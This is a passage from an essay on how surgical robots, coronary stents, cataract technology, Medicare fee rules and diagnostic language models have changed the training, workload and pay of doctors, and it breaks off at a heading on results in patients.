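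She estimates that the robot cut complications by 10 percentage points and shortened the hospital stay after surgery by about 45%. Without the robot, the less skilled half of surgeons had a complication rate about 6 percentage points higher than the more skilled half, but with it the gap almost disappeared. She attributes this to the robot doing some of what used to set the best surgeons apart, such as holding an instrument perfectly still.

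Weaker surgeons used the robot less, even though their patients had the most to gain. If these surgeons had used it as often as the stronger ones, the men who switched to robotic surgery would have had a benefit nearly 5 points larger than the average.

To test the distance method, Ashtari Tafti checked that living near a hospital that would later buy a robot did not predict better results before the purchase, and that distance to a robot did not predict deaths from heart attacks. These checks would miss the effect of extra practice, because hospitals with robots attract more patients, and the practice their surgeons gain would improve results only after the purchase. The skill ratio is also rough. Allowing for differences between hospitals removed about 80% of the variation she had first attributed to surgeons. With a third version of the measure, based on emergency patients, the skill gap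 in non-robotic surgery was no longer statistically significant.

Her results look better for the robot than the randomized trials do. Both could be right if the trials mostly used excellent surgeons, who gain little from the robot. She also mainly compared the robot with open surgery, the usual way to remove a prostate before the robot.

Under Autor and Thompson's rule, a tool that takes over an expert task should let more people into the occupation and lower pay. Surgical robots may have begun to take over the task of keeping a steady hand, but they can't quickly bring in more surgeons or lower pay this way, because the profession controls who may operate. Ashtari Tafti has no data on pay, which could also change for other reasons, such as payers cutting the fee for an operation that has become quicker. She expects the kind of person who becomes a surgeon to change, and older surgeons may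 be able to keep working after their hands become less steady.

All the surgeons she could rate had been operating before 2008, so they had learned to remove a prostate without a robot. Her study shows that the robot narrows the gap between trained surgeons. It can't show how well the robot would serve surgeons who had learned only with it, as Beane's residents were in danger of doing.

### Training for the robot in 2025 and 2026

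Britain is expanding robotic surgery before it has a common way of teaching it. NHS England, which runs the public health service, plans half a million robot-assisted operations a year by 2035. London's hospitals have 28 machines and the South West's have six, according to Healthcare Management's *Concerns raised about equitable access to robotic surgery*. A trainee's chance of learning robotic surgery therefore depends partly on where they train.

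Francis, Shakir and colleagues (2026), in *National multi-specialty robotic surgery training curriculum and implementation for UK surgical residents*, describe current training as variable, dependent on local resources and not standardized nationally. Between September and December 2025, they asked experts from several surgical specialties four rounds of questions to reach agreement on what a national curriculum should contain. The study gathered expert opinion, and it will take years to find out whether residents taught under such a curriculum operate better.

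The American minimums for 2025 include keyhole operations but set no separate figure for robotic ones. Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery, a standard course and test modelled on the idea of the keyhole test, has existed for years, but no single programme is generally accepted. Much as with keyhole surgery, hospitals have bought the equipment before agreeing on the training.

Robotic surgeons also have to keep practising. In *A national cross-sectional analysis of stakeholder views*, 61 trained robotic surgeons estimated how many cases a year a surgeon needs to stay proficient. The most common minimum was 26, and almost half thought 52 would be ideal. A surgeon who must also keep up open and keyhole surgery has to fit these cases into the same working hours.

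Keyhole and robotic surgery both involve placing the instruments, positioning the patient and handling the camera. *The Future of Surgical Training* cites studies in which people with keyhole training did robotic tasks faster and with fewer mistakes than people without it. Trained keyhole surgeons therefore have less to learn than beginners when they take up robotic surgery. Open surgery has much less in common with either.

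### Robots that do a step by themselves

Unlike the robots discussed so far, some machines now cut without anyone steering them. In one treatment for an enlarged prostate, the surgeon draws an outline on an ultrasound image around the tissue to be removed, and the machine then removes it with a jet of water.

In July 2025, a team led by Axel Krieger at Johns Hopkins University reported a robot that could make more of the decisions itself. It had learned from videos of surgeons operating on pig tissue, and it carried out the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the artery next to it. This part consists of 17 tasks and includes the step at which keyhole surgeons used to injure patients. The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders it tried and corrected some of its own errors, but it was slower than a surgeon.

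The eight gallbladders came from dead pigs, which do not bleed or breathe, and eight is a small sample. A robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still succeed on eight in a row about one time in twenty. Showing with similar confidence that the robot's rate of serious error is below the 0.2% of open surgery would take about 1,500 consecutive successes.

If it gets there, whether surgeons could train for less time would depend on who takes over when the machine stops. The surgeons of 1991 had to switch to open surgery in 4.7% of their keyhole patients, so one who removed 100 gallbladders a year did about five open operations besides those planned as open from the start. If a better machine cut the figure to 1%, the same surgeon would do one a year, probably on the patient with the most inflamed and confusing abdomen. With less practice, the surgeon would be worse at open surgery when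 it was needed. Beane makes the same point about automation in general, that the more reliable the system, the more depends on the person who steps in.

So far each machine has added to what surgeons must know, as Jones's burden of knowledge would predict, because they have still needed the older technique when the newer one failed. Hospitals could divide the burden by keeping a few surgeons who do open surgery every week and calling them in for emergencies. That would shorten everyone else's training, but it would work only where one of these surgeons could reach the patient in time.

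One surgical skill has also become largely unnecessary. Surgeons used to operate on many stomach ulcers, and Drake and colleagues list ulcer drugs among the reasons why residents' operations have changed. If a drug fails, the patient is not in the middle of an operation, so doctors can usually try another treatment first. Few residents now need much practice at ulcer surgery, but all of them still have to be able to finish a gallbladder operation by hand.

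## Coronary stents and the demand for heart surgeons

Surgeons adopted the keyhole camera and the robot themselves, so they kept their patients. But cardiologists, heart specialists who do not perform open surgery, adopted the balloon and the stent and began treating some of the surgeons' patients.

### Two treatments for a blocked artery

The coronary arteries supply the heart muscle with blood. Deposits that narrow them may cause chest pain, called angina, and a sudden blockage causes a heart attack. In a bypass operation, a surgeon opens the chest and attaches a piece of vein or artery that carries blood around the blockage. In angioplasty, a cardiologist makes a small cut, threads a catheter, a thin tube with a balloon at its tip, through the blood vessels to the blockage, and inflates the balloon to widen the artery.

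American doctors first performed angioplasty in 1978. The artery often narrowed again afterwards, so cardiologists at first treated mainly patients with mild disease and left severe cases to surgeons. In the mid-1990s cardiologists began inserting stents, small coils that prop the artery open. The share of angioplasty patients in New York State who received a stent rose from 1% in 1993 to 71% in 1997 (Cutler and Huckman, 2003, *Technological development and medical productivity*).

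American cardiologists did about 2,000 angioplasties in 1979 and 235,000 in 1988. Bypass surgery was growing too. In 1993 hospitals recorded 485,000 bypass grafts and 398,000 angioplasties, according to CDC's *Monitoring Health Care in America* (1996). Federal agencies count these procedures in different ways, so the table below uses a single national database of hospital stays. Its figures for 1997 and 2004 come from *Life-saving surgery for heart patients increases by more than one-third*, a release from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The 2016 figures come from *Trends in Characteristics and Outcomes of Hospital Inpatients Undergoing Coronary Revascularization* (Alkhouli, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2020).

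| | 1997 | 2004 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angioplasties, with or without a stent | 581,000 | 791,000 | 441,000 |
| Bypass operations | 431,000 | 308,000 | 202,000 |
| Angioplasties per bypass operation | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Between 1997 and 2004, the annual number of bypass operations fell by 123,000 while the number of angioplasties rose by 210,000. After 2004 both procedures declined, angioplasty by 44% and bypass by 34%. The database leaves out patients who went home the same day, so angioplasty probably fell by less. Still, stents do not explain the later decline in bypass surgery well. Alkhouli and colleagues suggest that it declined because trials had shown drugs to be effective for patients with stable disease, doctors had adopted stricter criteria for both procedures, and prevention had improved.

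### Replaced operations and extra patients

Cutler and Huckman used New York State hospital records from 1982 to 2000 to estimate how many angioplasty patients there would otherwise have had a bypass, which the national totals can't show. They call angioplasty in place of a bypass *treatment substitution*, and angioplasty in place of drugs alone *treatment expansion*.

They compared the state's 62 counties. In simplified form, their equation is:

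bypass rate = β × angioplasty rate + fixed differences between counties + statewide changes each year + other county characteristics

The rates are procedures per 1,000 residents aged 45 and over. If angioplasty is replacing bypass, counties that do more angioplasty will do less bypass, which lowers β. The level of β is unreliable because doctors in some counties may favour drugs over both procedures, which would make the two rates rise and fall together. But if this bias stays about the same over time, a change in β still measures a change in substitution.

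β fell by 0.25 to 0.32 between 1989–1991 and 1998–2000, depending on the version of the model. By the late 1990s, then, roughly 25 to 32 of every 100 additional angioplasties replaced a bypass, and the rest went to people who would otherwise have had only drugs. Many of these extra patients benefited. In one trial, 64% of patients who had an angioplasty were free of angina after six months, compared with 46% of those on drugs. Although an angioplasty cost less than a bypass, total spending rose because so many more people were treated.

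At first, surgeons did more operations even as their share of patients shrank. From 1993 to 1995, bypass operations in New York rose by 16% while angioplasties rose by 29%. The shift was clearest among patients with the worst disease, meaning at least three diseased arteries or a blockage in the left main artery. Cardiologists treated 13% of these patients in 1993 but accounted for 36% of the growth in this group over the next two years. After 1997 the number of bypass operations also fell, and by 2008 it was 47% below its peak, according to *Myocardial Revascularization in New York State*.

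New York did fewer of both procedures than most states, so substitution may have accounted for a different share of the growth in angioplasty elsewhere. Substitution may also have increased after the study ended. If angioplasty had replaced every bypass lost nationally between 1997 and 2004, substitution would account for 59% of the growth in angioplasty.

In the earlier arithmetic on elasticity, a cheaper service could raise demand for the expert who provides it. Angioplasty did increase demand for heart procedures, but most of the new work went to cardiologists. A heart surgeon in 1985 could have correctly predicted that far more people would have their arteries treated and still been wrong about the prospects for heart surgeons.

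### Who chose the treatment

Cardiologists also had the advantage of seeing the patient first. Doctors need to know where the arteries are blocked to choose a treatment, and a cardiologist finds out by passing a catheter to the heart and taking X-ray pictures. The same cardiologist can often then place a stent.

A study summarized by NEJM Clinician covered 16,142 New York patients who had this test between 2005 and 2007. For 64% of them, the cardiologist who did the test also made the final recommendation. When professional guidelines pointed to a bypass, these cardiologists recommended one for only 53% of patients and a stent for 34%. Some patients may have refused open surgery, so the gap does not prove that cardiologists favoured their own procedure. Still, surgeons could lose patients they had never met, even when the guidelines recommended a bypass.

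Control of the new tool therefore mattered as much as the tool's quality. The cardiologists who held the catheter gained work from both substitution and expansion, and had a large say in who went to the surgeon. (In mathematics, AI companies own the new tool, and no rival group of experts does.)

### Empty training places

Most American heart surgeons at the time trained for five years in general surgery and then for two or three more in cardiothoracic surgery, which covers the heart, lungs and other organs in the chest. *Comparison of cardiothoracic surgery training in usa and germany* (Tchantchaleishvili, Mokashi and colleagues, 2010) lists the training places available for this last stage.

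| Year | Places | Applicants | Share of places filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 146 | 197 | 96% |
| 2000 | 139 | 156 | 92% |
| 2004 | 141 | 161 | 94% |
| 2006 | 139 | 104 | 72% |
| 2008 | 130 | 96 | 67% |

Bypass operations had been falling for about seven years before training places in heart surgery began to go unfilled in large numbers. Hospitals barely reduced the number they offered. Long training delays the response to falling demand, because a resident who chose surgery in the late 1990s planning to become a heart surgeon had already trained for years by the time the job market weakened.

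Lost operations explain only part of the fall in applicants. The number of applicants fell by a fifth between 1996 and 1999, when bypass surgery was at or near its peak. *The Current and Future Landscape of Cardiothoracic Surgery in the United States* (Bravo, Kronquist and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people most often named working hours and the length of training as barriers to a surgical career, and most were neutral about expected income. Heart surgery had always had those drawbacks, but they probably put off more people once jobs were scarce.

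The evidence on pay is mixed. Tchantchaleishvili and colleagues attribute dissatisfaction among newly trained surgeons to a lack of jobs, low fees and lifestyle. Yet they put the pay of American cardiothoracic surgeons at $245,000 to $621,000 a year, when a trainee in the eighth year after medical school earned about $60,000. Established surgeons remained well paid, and surgeons just finishing their training were the most affected.

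The average number of bypasses per surgeon also fell. The 308,000 bypasses in 2004 work out to about 77 for each of the roughly 4,000 cardiothoracic surgeons practising in 2005. The 202,000 in 2016 work out to about 39 to 45 each, based on 2021 counts that range from 4,449 to 5,200 surgeons depending on the source. These averages include surgeons who operate only on lungs, so a typical heart surgeon did more. Lung surgery also gave the specialty other work, making up about 42% of all cardiothoracic operations in the 2010 figures that Bravo and colleagues use.

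### Patients who did better with surgery

Trials identified a group of patients for whom stents were not as good as a bypass. Otherwise, surgeons might have lost nearly all of this work. In BARI, the largest trial that Cutler and Huckman describe, researchers at 18 sites in the United States and Canada recruited patients with more than one diseased artery between 1988 and 1991 and randomly assigned them to bypass or angioplasty. Five years later, patients without diabetes were about as likely to be alive with either treatment, but significantly fewer diabetic patients had died after a bypass than after angioplasty. Two other trials found no significant difference in deaths, one after two years and the other after five.

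These trials took place before stents became common, but the review *Fast-Track Extubation After Cardiac Surgery* still describes bypass as the standard treatment for severe disease. According to the 2021 American guidelines it cites, bypass improves survival for patients who have several diseased arteries and a heart that pumps weakly.

The mix of patients suggests that diabetes helped keep demand for bypass surgery from falling further. Surgeons did about 289,000 bypass operations a year in 2003–2007 and 202,000 a year in 2013–2016, based on yearly averages calculated from the period totals in Alkhouli and colleagues. Almost the whole decline was in operations on patients without diabetes, which fell from 192,000 to 105,000 a year, while operations on patients with diabetes stayed at about 97,000.

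Diabetes became more common over those years, and hospitals may have recorded it more thoroughly, so a diabetic patient's chance of having a bypass may still have fallen. The floor under demand for bypass surgery would also disappear if stents improved enough. Alkhouli and colleagues found that bypass surgery levelled off at about 200,000 operations a year from 2010. A separate count for 2019 was 161,816, though the two may not include the same operations.

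### Heart valves through a catheter

Surgeons fared better when the next catheter treatment arrived. The aortic valve, at the heart's main outlet, can stiffen and narrow with age. A surgeon can open the chest and replace it. Since 2002, doctors have also been able to pass a folded replacement valve through a catheter and open it inside the old one.

In New York, catheter valves made up more than a third of all aortic valve replacements within three years of their introduction, according to *Adoption and Diffusion of Medical Technology*. In 2019, American patients received 72,991 catheter valves and 57,626 valves put in by open surgery.

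As with angioplasty, many of the extra patients would previously have had no procedure. Cerda, in a 2026 essay for the Society of Thoracic Surgeons, reports that the rate of aortic valve replacement among Medicare patients rose by nearly 60% between 2012 and 2019. Many people in their eighties had previously been too frail for open surgery.

The difference is that surgeons took part. Cardiologists and surgeons typically decide together, as a "heart team", which valve each patient should have. Cerda writes that valve programmes need a surgeon in the room, and one in the building in case something goes wrong. The essay aims to recruit students to the specialty, so it is likely to stress the need for surgeons, but a patient may need open-chest surgery within minutes if a catheter procedure goes badly.

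Catheter valves also wear out or become infected, and a surgeon may then have to remove them. *The Legacy of the First Valve*, a review, cites a study which found that heart surgery after a catheter valve grew by 4,235% between 2012 and 2023. The percentage is so large because such operations were very rare at the start. Another study searched the national surgical database for operations between July 2011 and March 2015 and found only 123 in which surgeons replaced a catheter valve by open surgery. This work may grow because younger patients, who are likely to outlive their catheter valves, now receive them, but it could not yet have made up for the lost bypasses.

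### Trainees return

According to Bravo and colleagues, the number of applicants rose from 160 in 2012 to a peak of 269 in 2021, and by 2022 every training place was full again. In 2026, 164 doctors competed for the 98 places open to those who had already trained in general surgery, and all were filled (NRMP's *Thoracic Surgery and Vascular Surgery* (2026)). Graduates of American medical schools took about four in five of these places, up from fewer than half in 2008.

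The specialty had also created a shorter route, a six-year programme straight from medical school. In 2025 it offered 54 places and filled them all, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How thoracic, vascular surgery fared on Match Day 2025* (2025). Together, the two routes take about 150 new trainees a year, close to the 146 places of 1996.

The recovery looks larger when measured by the number of trainees. Henn, Mokadam and colleagues report in *How we Solved the Shortage of Cardiothoracic Surgeons* that this number rose from 230 in 2008–2009 to 519 in 2022–2023. But a doctor on the six-year route counts as a trainee for six years, rather than two or three on the older route, so the growth of the six-year route would have raised the total even if no more people had entered training. The number who finished rose by only 13% between 2012 and 2018–2022, to 127 a year.

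The recovery more likely began with the slump itself than with catheter valves. Fewer surgeons were finishing training, so those who did faced less competition for jobs, and the next applicants could see that. Catheter valves can't have started the recovery by themselves, because the share of training places filled had already risen from 67% in 2008 to 80% in 2012, when the valves were still new in America and bypass surgery was not growing. Valve work and an ageing population then gave applicants further reasons to apply.

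Henn and colleagues found that the number of practising surgeons rose from 4,000 in 2005 to 5,200 in 2021, although forecasters in the early 2000s had expected a severe shortage. Bravo and colleagues, using a different count, found a slight fall between 2016 and 2021. The profession is as large as it is partly because surgeons retire late. Those who took the ten-yearly recertification exam between 2018 and 2024 were 60 on average (Daniel, DeCamp and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding our thoracic surgery workforce*). The exam leaves out the youngest surgeons, but the average still implies that many surgeons will retire soon.

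Forecasts of a shortage of heart surgeons vary widely. STS cites a federal projection of a 31% shortage of surgeons in the United States by 2035, and uses it to argue for more publicly funded training places. Bravo and colleagues expect a 12% shortfall by 2050. Henn and colleagues think no shortfall is necessary if training programmes keep filling their places. All of these forecasts depend on how doctors will treat heart disease decades from now, and stents upset earlier expectations. Meanwhile, STS found in a 2025 survey of more than 1,100 surgeons that heart surgeons' pay had risen 5% in a year.

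Cardiology has kept its lead, filling all 1,347 of its general training places in 2026 from 2,141 applicants, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Cardiology's 2026 Match by the numbers*. Bravo and colleagues suggest that surgical trainees could learn advanced catheter skills to help treat heart attacks. If programmes adopt the idea, surgeons will learn to use the tool that took away many of their bypass patients, almost fifty years after it was first used in America.

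## Cataract surgery and what a faster operation pays

Unlike heart surgeons, who lost patients to another kind of doctor, eye surgeons who remove cataracts kept their patients as their tools improved, but the payment for each operation fell. The price is easy to follow because Medicare, which insures older Americans, publishes its fees. Cataract removal is also Medicare's most common operation, according to *How Medicare cuts could disproportionately affect this ASC procedure* (Becker's ASC Review).

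### A smaller cut in the eye

A cataract is a clouding of the eye's lens, which sits behind the pupil in a thin, transparent capsule. Until about the 1970s, surgeons usually made a long cut around the edge of the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and took out the lens and capsule together. Patients spent days in hospital and then needed very thick glasses to make up for the missing lens. During the 1980s, surgeons began to leave the back of the capsule in place and put a plastic lens in it. They still needed a cut about 10 millimetres long and stitches to close it.

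The American eye surgeon Charles Kelman had introduced another method in 1967. A hollow needle vibrating at ultrasonic frequency breaks up the lens and sucks out the pieces through a cut of about 3 millimetres. At first, surgeons had to enlarge the cut to insert the rigid plastic replacement lens, which was about 6 millimetres wide. Folding lenses, which open inside the eye, removed that need. The cut now usually seals without stitches, and most patients have only a local anaesthetic and go home the same day.

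The machine breaks up the lens, but the surgeon does the delicate work around it. Looking through a microscope, the surgeon tears a round opening in the front of the capsule, then has to clear out the lens without piercing the back, which is only a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. If it tears, pieces of lens can fall to the back of the eye, and the patient may need a second operation. Some cataracts are too hard for ultrasound and still need the larger cut. Residents now train on the newer method. Saad Filho, Moreto and colleagues (2020), in *Costs and outcomes of phacoemulsification for cataracts performed by residents*, compared 576 ultrasound operations by third-year residents in Brazil in 2011 with 274 that their predecessors did by the older method in 1997.

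In Autor and Thompson's terms, ultrasound left the hardest task with the expert, so it did not let people with less training perform the operation. Their model would predict higher pay, but it assumes that a market sets the price.

### How Medicare sets the price

Since 1992 Medicare has paid doctors from a national price list. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, describes the method in *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026). Every service has three scores, called *relative value units*, for the doctor's work, the costs of running a practice and malpractice insurance. CMS adds them up and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor, with an adjustment for local costs:

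fee = (work + practice costs + malpractice insurance) × conversion factor

Medicare's 2025 fee to the surgeon for a routine cataract operation was $521.75. Medicare calculates this by adding the operation's relative value units for the surgeon's work (7.35), practice expenses (8.23) and malpractice insurance (0.55), then multiplying the total by $32.3465. The fee also covers follow-up visits in the next 90 days. Medicare pays the hospital or surgical centre separately.

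The work score depends on how long the service takes and how demanding it is. A committee run by the American Medical Association (AMA) surveys doctors who perform the service about how long it takes them and how it compares with other services. It then recommends a score, which CMS usually accepts. The score stays the same until the next review, so surgeons who get faster in the meantime keep the whole gain.

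Cataract surgery came up for review in 2018. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2019) surveyed eye surgeons to defend the existing score, but the committee recommended a lower one. For 2020, CMS proposed cutting the fee from $654 to about $557, or 15%, according to Ophthalmology Management, a trade magazine. Doctors have a reason to overstate their times in these surveys, because their answers can lower their own pay. CMS has called the surveys subjective and criticized their low response rates, TechTarget reports.

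### The fee since 2018

The table gives Medicare's fee to the surgeon for a routine operation. The 2018 and 2025 figures come from Ophthalmology Management, and the 2026 figure from Medical Billers and Coders, a billing company. The 2020 figure is the estimate in the proposal. The third column adjusts for consumer price inflation, assumed to be 3% in 2026.

| Year | Fee | Fee in 2025 dollars | Operations needed to match the real income from 100 in 2018 |
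|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $656 | $840 | 100 |
| 2020 | $557 | $690 | about 120 |
| 2025 | $522 | $522 | about 160 |
| 2026 | $463 | about $450 | about 190 |

The fee lost nearly half its purchasing power in eight years, but faster surgery explains only part of the loss. Dividing the 2018 fee by that year's conversion factor gives 18.23 units, compared with 16.13 in 2025. If CMS had kept the 2018 units, the 2025 fee would have been about $590, which is 30% below the 2018 fee after inflation. Most of the decline therefore came from the conversion factor, which applies to nearly every doctor's fees and does not rise automatically with inflation. Dustin French of Northwestern University told Ophthalmology Times that the conversion factor had fallen 47% since 2003 after inflation. The AMA estimates that Medicare's payments to doctors fell 33% between 2001 and 2025, relative to the costs of running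 a practice.

### Fee per operation and fee per hour

A surgeon's hourly income depends on speed as well as the fee. If the fee is multiplied by f and the time per operation by t, the hourly fee is multiplied by f ÷ t. For example, a surgeon who used to get $1,000 for an hour-long operation and now gets $500 for a 20-minute one earns $1,500 an hour instead of $1,000.

Something like this may have happened when ultrasound replaced the long hospital operation, but it is harder to believe of recent years. The real fee in 2026 was about 53% of the 2018 fee, so surgeons would have had to cut their time per patient by the same proportion to keep their hourly income steady. For example, a surgeon who spent 40 minutes on each patient in 2018, including follow-up, would have had to spend about 21. The operation was already short by 2018, and a better needle does not shorten follow-up visits, so surgeons'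 hourly income from Medicare's fee has probably fallen.

One eye surgeon makes a similar argument in Ophthalmology Management. He accepts that operations became faster between 1982 and 2000 and have become faster since. But he doubts that many surgeons would agree that the average operation involves 51% less work, the amount by which the fee was cut before adjusting for inflation. If the fee falls by 51% and the work by only 30%, the payer takes all the savings from the faster operation and also cuts the surgeon's hourly fee by 30%.

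Surgeons can make up for a lower fee by operating more, but only if there are enough patients. Cataract surgery drew more patients when it became gentler, as gallbladder surgery had. Medicare's recent fee cuts did not bring in more patients, since a patient needs the operation only once per eye and many have extra insurance that covers their share of the bill. *Examining the Impact of Certificate of Need Laws on the Utilization*, a study of state rules on building new health facilities, found that use of the routine operation among Medicare patients fell by about 7% between 2017 and 2021, a period that includes the pandemic. The fee fell by about 16% over those years, so Medicare's total payments to surgeons for routine cataract operations would have fallen by roughly a fifth.

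Many surgeons have other income. Some own shares in surgical centres, which Medicare pays separately, and Medicare lets surgeons charge patients extra for lenses that also reduce the need for glasses. Their total earnings may therefore have held up better than the fee.

### A cut for getting faster

From January 2026 CMS stopped relying on reviews of one service at a time. It made a 2.5% cut, called an *efficiency adjustment*, to the work scores of most services that doctors do not bill by time. CMS said the cut was for services "that we expect to accrue gains in efficiency over time", according to HealthLeaders. Regulators reason that Medicare overpays for these services because better technology and smoother routines make them easier, Healthcare Dive reports.

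A doctor who bills by time is paid less when a 30-minute conversation takes 20 minutes, but a surgeon who finishes an operation early is paid the same. CMS therefore exempted office visits, care management and mental health services from the adjustment. It also exempted some maternity services, services on Medicare's telehealth list and services new in 2026. The adjustment covers about 7,700 billing codes, down from nearly 9,000 in the proposal, according to Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm. The AMA says it covers 95% of all the services that doctors provide. That must be a share of the kinds of service, not of the number performed, because office visits are exempt and doctors bill for them constantly.

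CMS set the cut by adding up five years of the productivity adjustment in the Medicare Economic Index, its measure of doctors' costs, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025). That adjustment reflects productivity in the whole economy, not how much faster each service has become, so an operation that a new machine has halved in length gets the same cut as one that hasn't changed in twenty years.

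CMS plans to repeat the calculation every three years. Ten cuts of 2.5% would lower a work score by 22% over about three decades. Newer data would have given a 3.6% cut for 2026, but CMS chose 2.5% to move gradually. Ten cuts of 3.6% would lower the score by 31%.

The adjustment did little to the cataract fee, although the two often appear together in the trade press.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
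| Work | 7.35 | 7.17 |
| Practice costs | 8.23 | 6.16 |
| Malpractice insurance | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Conversion factor | $32.3465 | $33.4009 |
| Surgeon's fee | $521.75 | $462.94 |

The lower work score reduced the surgeon's fee by about $6 per operation. The ASCRS, the cataract surgeons' society, reported a cut in the score for practice costs, which reduced the fee by about $69. CMS made this cut because fewer doctors now run their own practices, and it thought Medicare was paying twice for overheads when doctors worked in hospitals or surgical centres. Without the practice-cost cut, the fee would have risen by about 2%, because Congress had raised the conversion factor for the year.

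### The doctors' objections

Dozens of physician organizations criticized the adjustment within days, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians criticize CMS' efficiency adjustment*. The ASCRS called it "flawed" in its magazine, EyeWorld. The American Academy of Osteopathy's *CY 2026 PFS Final Rule Review* points out that Medicare raises hospitals' payments each year for rising costs and then subtracts an amount for productivity. Doctors now face the subtraction without the increase. CMS can't easily answer this objection by showing that surgery has become faster, because hospitals have also become more productive and still get the increase.

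CMS answers that many of the scores rest on old estimates of how long a service takes, because the AMA's committee reviews only a small portion of them each year. OPEN MINDS's *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation* reports that CMS also cites official advisers who have long argued that Medicare pays too much for some procedures and too little for time-intensive care. A general cut corrects this bias on average, but it is unfair to any service whose score was already right.

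Some doctors objected less than others. In *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Provides Favorable Changes for Primary Care Physicians* (2025), the American College of Physicians, which represents internists, supports the 2026 price list overall but wants more work on the adjustment. Its members bill mostly for visits, which are exempt. They also gain from the cuts to others, because the law requires CMS to offset changes in the scores that would move total spending by more than $20 million. When scores fall, CMS raises the conversion factor, and the changes for 2026 raised it by about 0.5%. Part of the money surgeons lost for being faster therefore went to other doctors, and taxpayers saved almost nothing.

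### What the 2027 rule changed

CMS issued its 2027 price list on 4 November 2026. The conversion factor falls from $33.40 to $32.63 (Blake, *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*, 2026). Most of this 2.31% drop comes from the expiry of a 2.5% rise that Congress granted for 2026 alone (KFF, *Medicare Physician Payments*, 2026). The 2.5% efficiency adjustment stays in the work scores. CMS did not propose a second one for 2027, and the next is due in 2029. If the units for a cataract operation stayed at their 2026 level, the fee would be about $452, but CMS is also changing how it calculates practice costs.

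CMS also still reviews individual services. In its July proposal, it lowered the work scores of some services because it believed doctors now spent less time on them (Hananoki, Bucshon and Franco, *CMS Issues CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule*, 2026). CMS has also collected several years of data suggesting that many of the follow-up visits included in surgeons' fees never take place. The American Medical Association calls that data collection flawed, because CMS required only some doctors to report their visits (*2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary*, 2026). CMS has proposed pausing the collection, but it has also published what each operation would be worth without the visits. If CMS adopted those figures, cataract surgeons, whose fee covers 90 days of follow-up, could have that fee cut again.

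## Language models that diagnose

Scanners gave doctors better pictures, and robots gave surgeons steadier instruments. Software for mammograms and colonoscopies can spot abnormalities, but each program looks for one kind in one kind of image. A language model can read a full description of a patient in ordinary words and reply with a diagnosis and a plan. That judgement is much of what people go to a doctor for, so these models are the closest medical parallel to AI that writes proofs.

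### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model makes doctors better at diagnosis. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. The others had only their usual resources, such as Google. The cases came from real patients but had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

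For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed next steps such as tests. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone, with instructions the researchers had refined beforehand, scored 92%.

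Goh and colleagues estimate, imprecisely, that the model outscored doctors working without it by 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30. The scoring also rewarded thorough written answers, which suits a model better than a doctor working under time pressure, so the gap in diagnostic ability may have been smaller. Clinicians had picked out and summarized the relevant facts in each case, which is a large part of diagnosis. For that reason, Goh and colleagues warned against using the result to justify diagnosis without a doctor.

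### Newer models on written cases and hospital records

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same six cases to o1-preview, a newer model than GPT-4 that OpenAI released in September 2024. They also gave it five cases from *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a randomized trial in which 92 doctors decided, with or without GPT-4, how to treat patients and what to do next.

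| Median score | Doctors, usual resources | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | o1-preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six diagnostic cases | 74% | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Five management cases | 34% | 41% | 42% | 86% |

GPT-4 helped doctors with the management cases, but only raised their scores to about its own level. The next model, o1-preview, scored twice as high. The exact size of the jump is uncertain because different doctors graded o1-preview's answers and there were only five cases.

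Brodeur and colleagues also tested the model on 143 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of them, and its first choice was right in 52%. Some of these cases may have been in its training data, but it did about as well on those published after its training cutoff.

Microsoft has since reported a larger gap on complex cases. Its system imitates a panel of clinical experts and works towards a diagnosis step by step. It was more than twice as accurate as general physicians (Revell (2026), *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). It diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly (Fox News, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026)) and chose tests with a lower estimated cost (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Claims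 Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026)). But these were simulations, and in practice a generalist would often ask a specialist about such a puzzling patient.

The test closest to ordinary practice used the records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 and two experienced doctors the same records at three stages, from arrival to admission. Other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. In the final version, published in *Science* in April 2026, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it for 67.1% of 76 patients on arrival, while the doctors did so for 50.0% and 55.3%, epocrates reports. In the earlier version of the paper, which had 79 patients, the better doctor was within four percentage points of the model by admission, when the records held more information.

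"It works for making diagnoses in the real world," said Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). The records were real, but the model and the two doctors gave second opinions from the records alone. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors mostly have to decide who needs help first, where to send each patient and what to do immediately. A better list of diagnoses may or may not improve those decisions.

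### Results in patients

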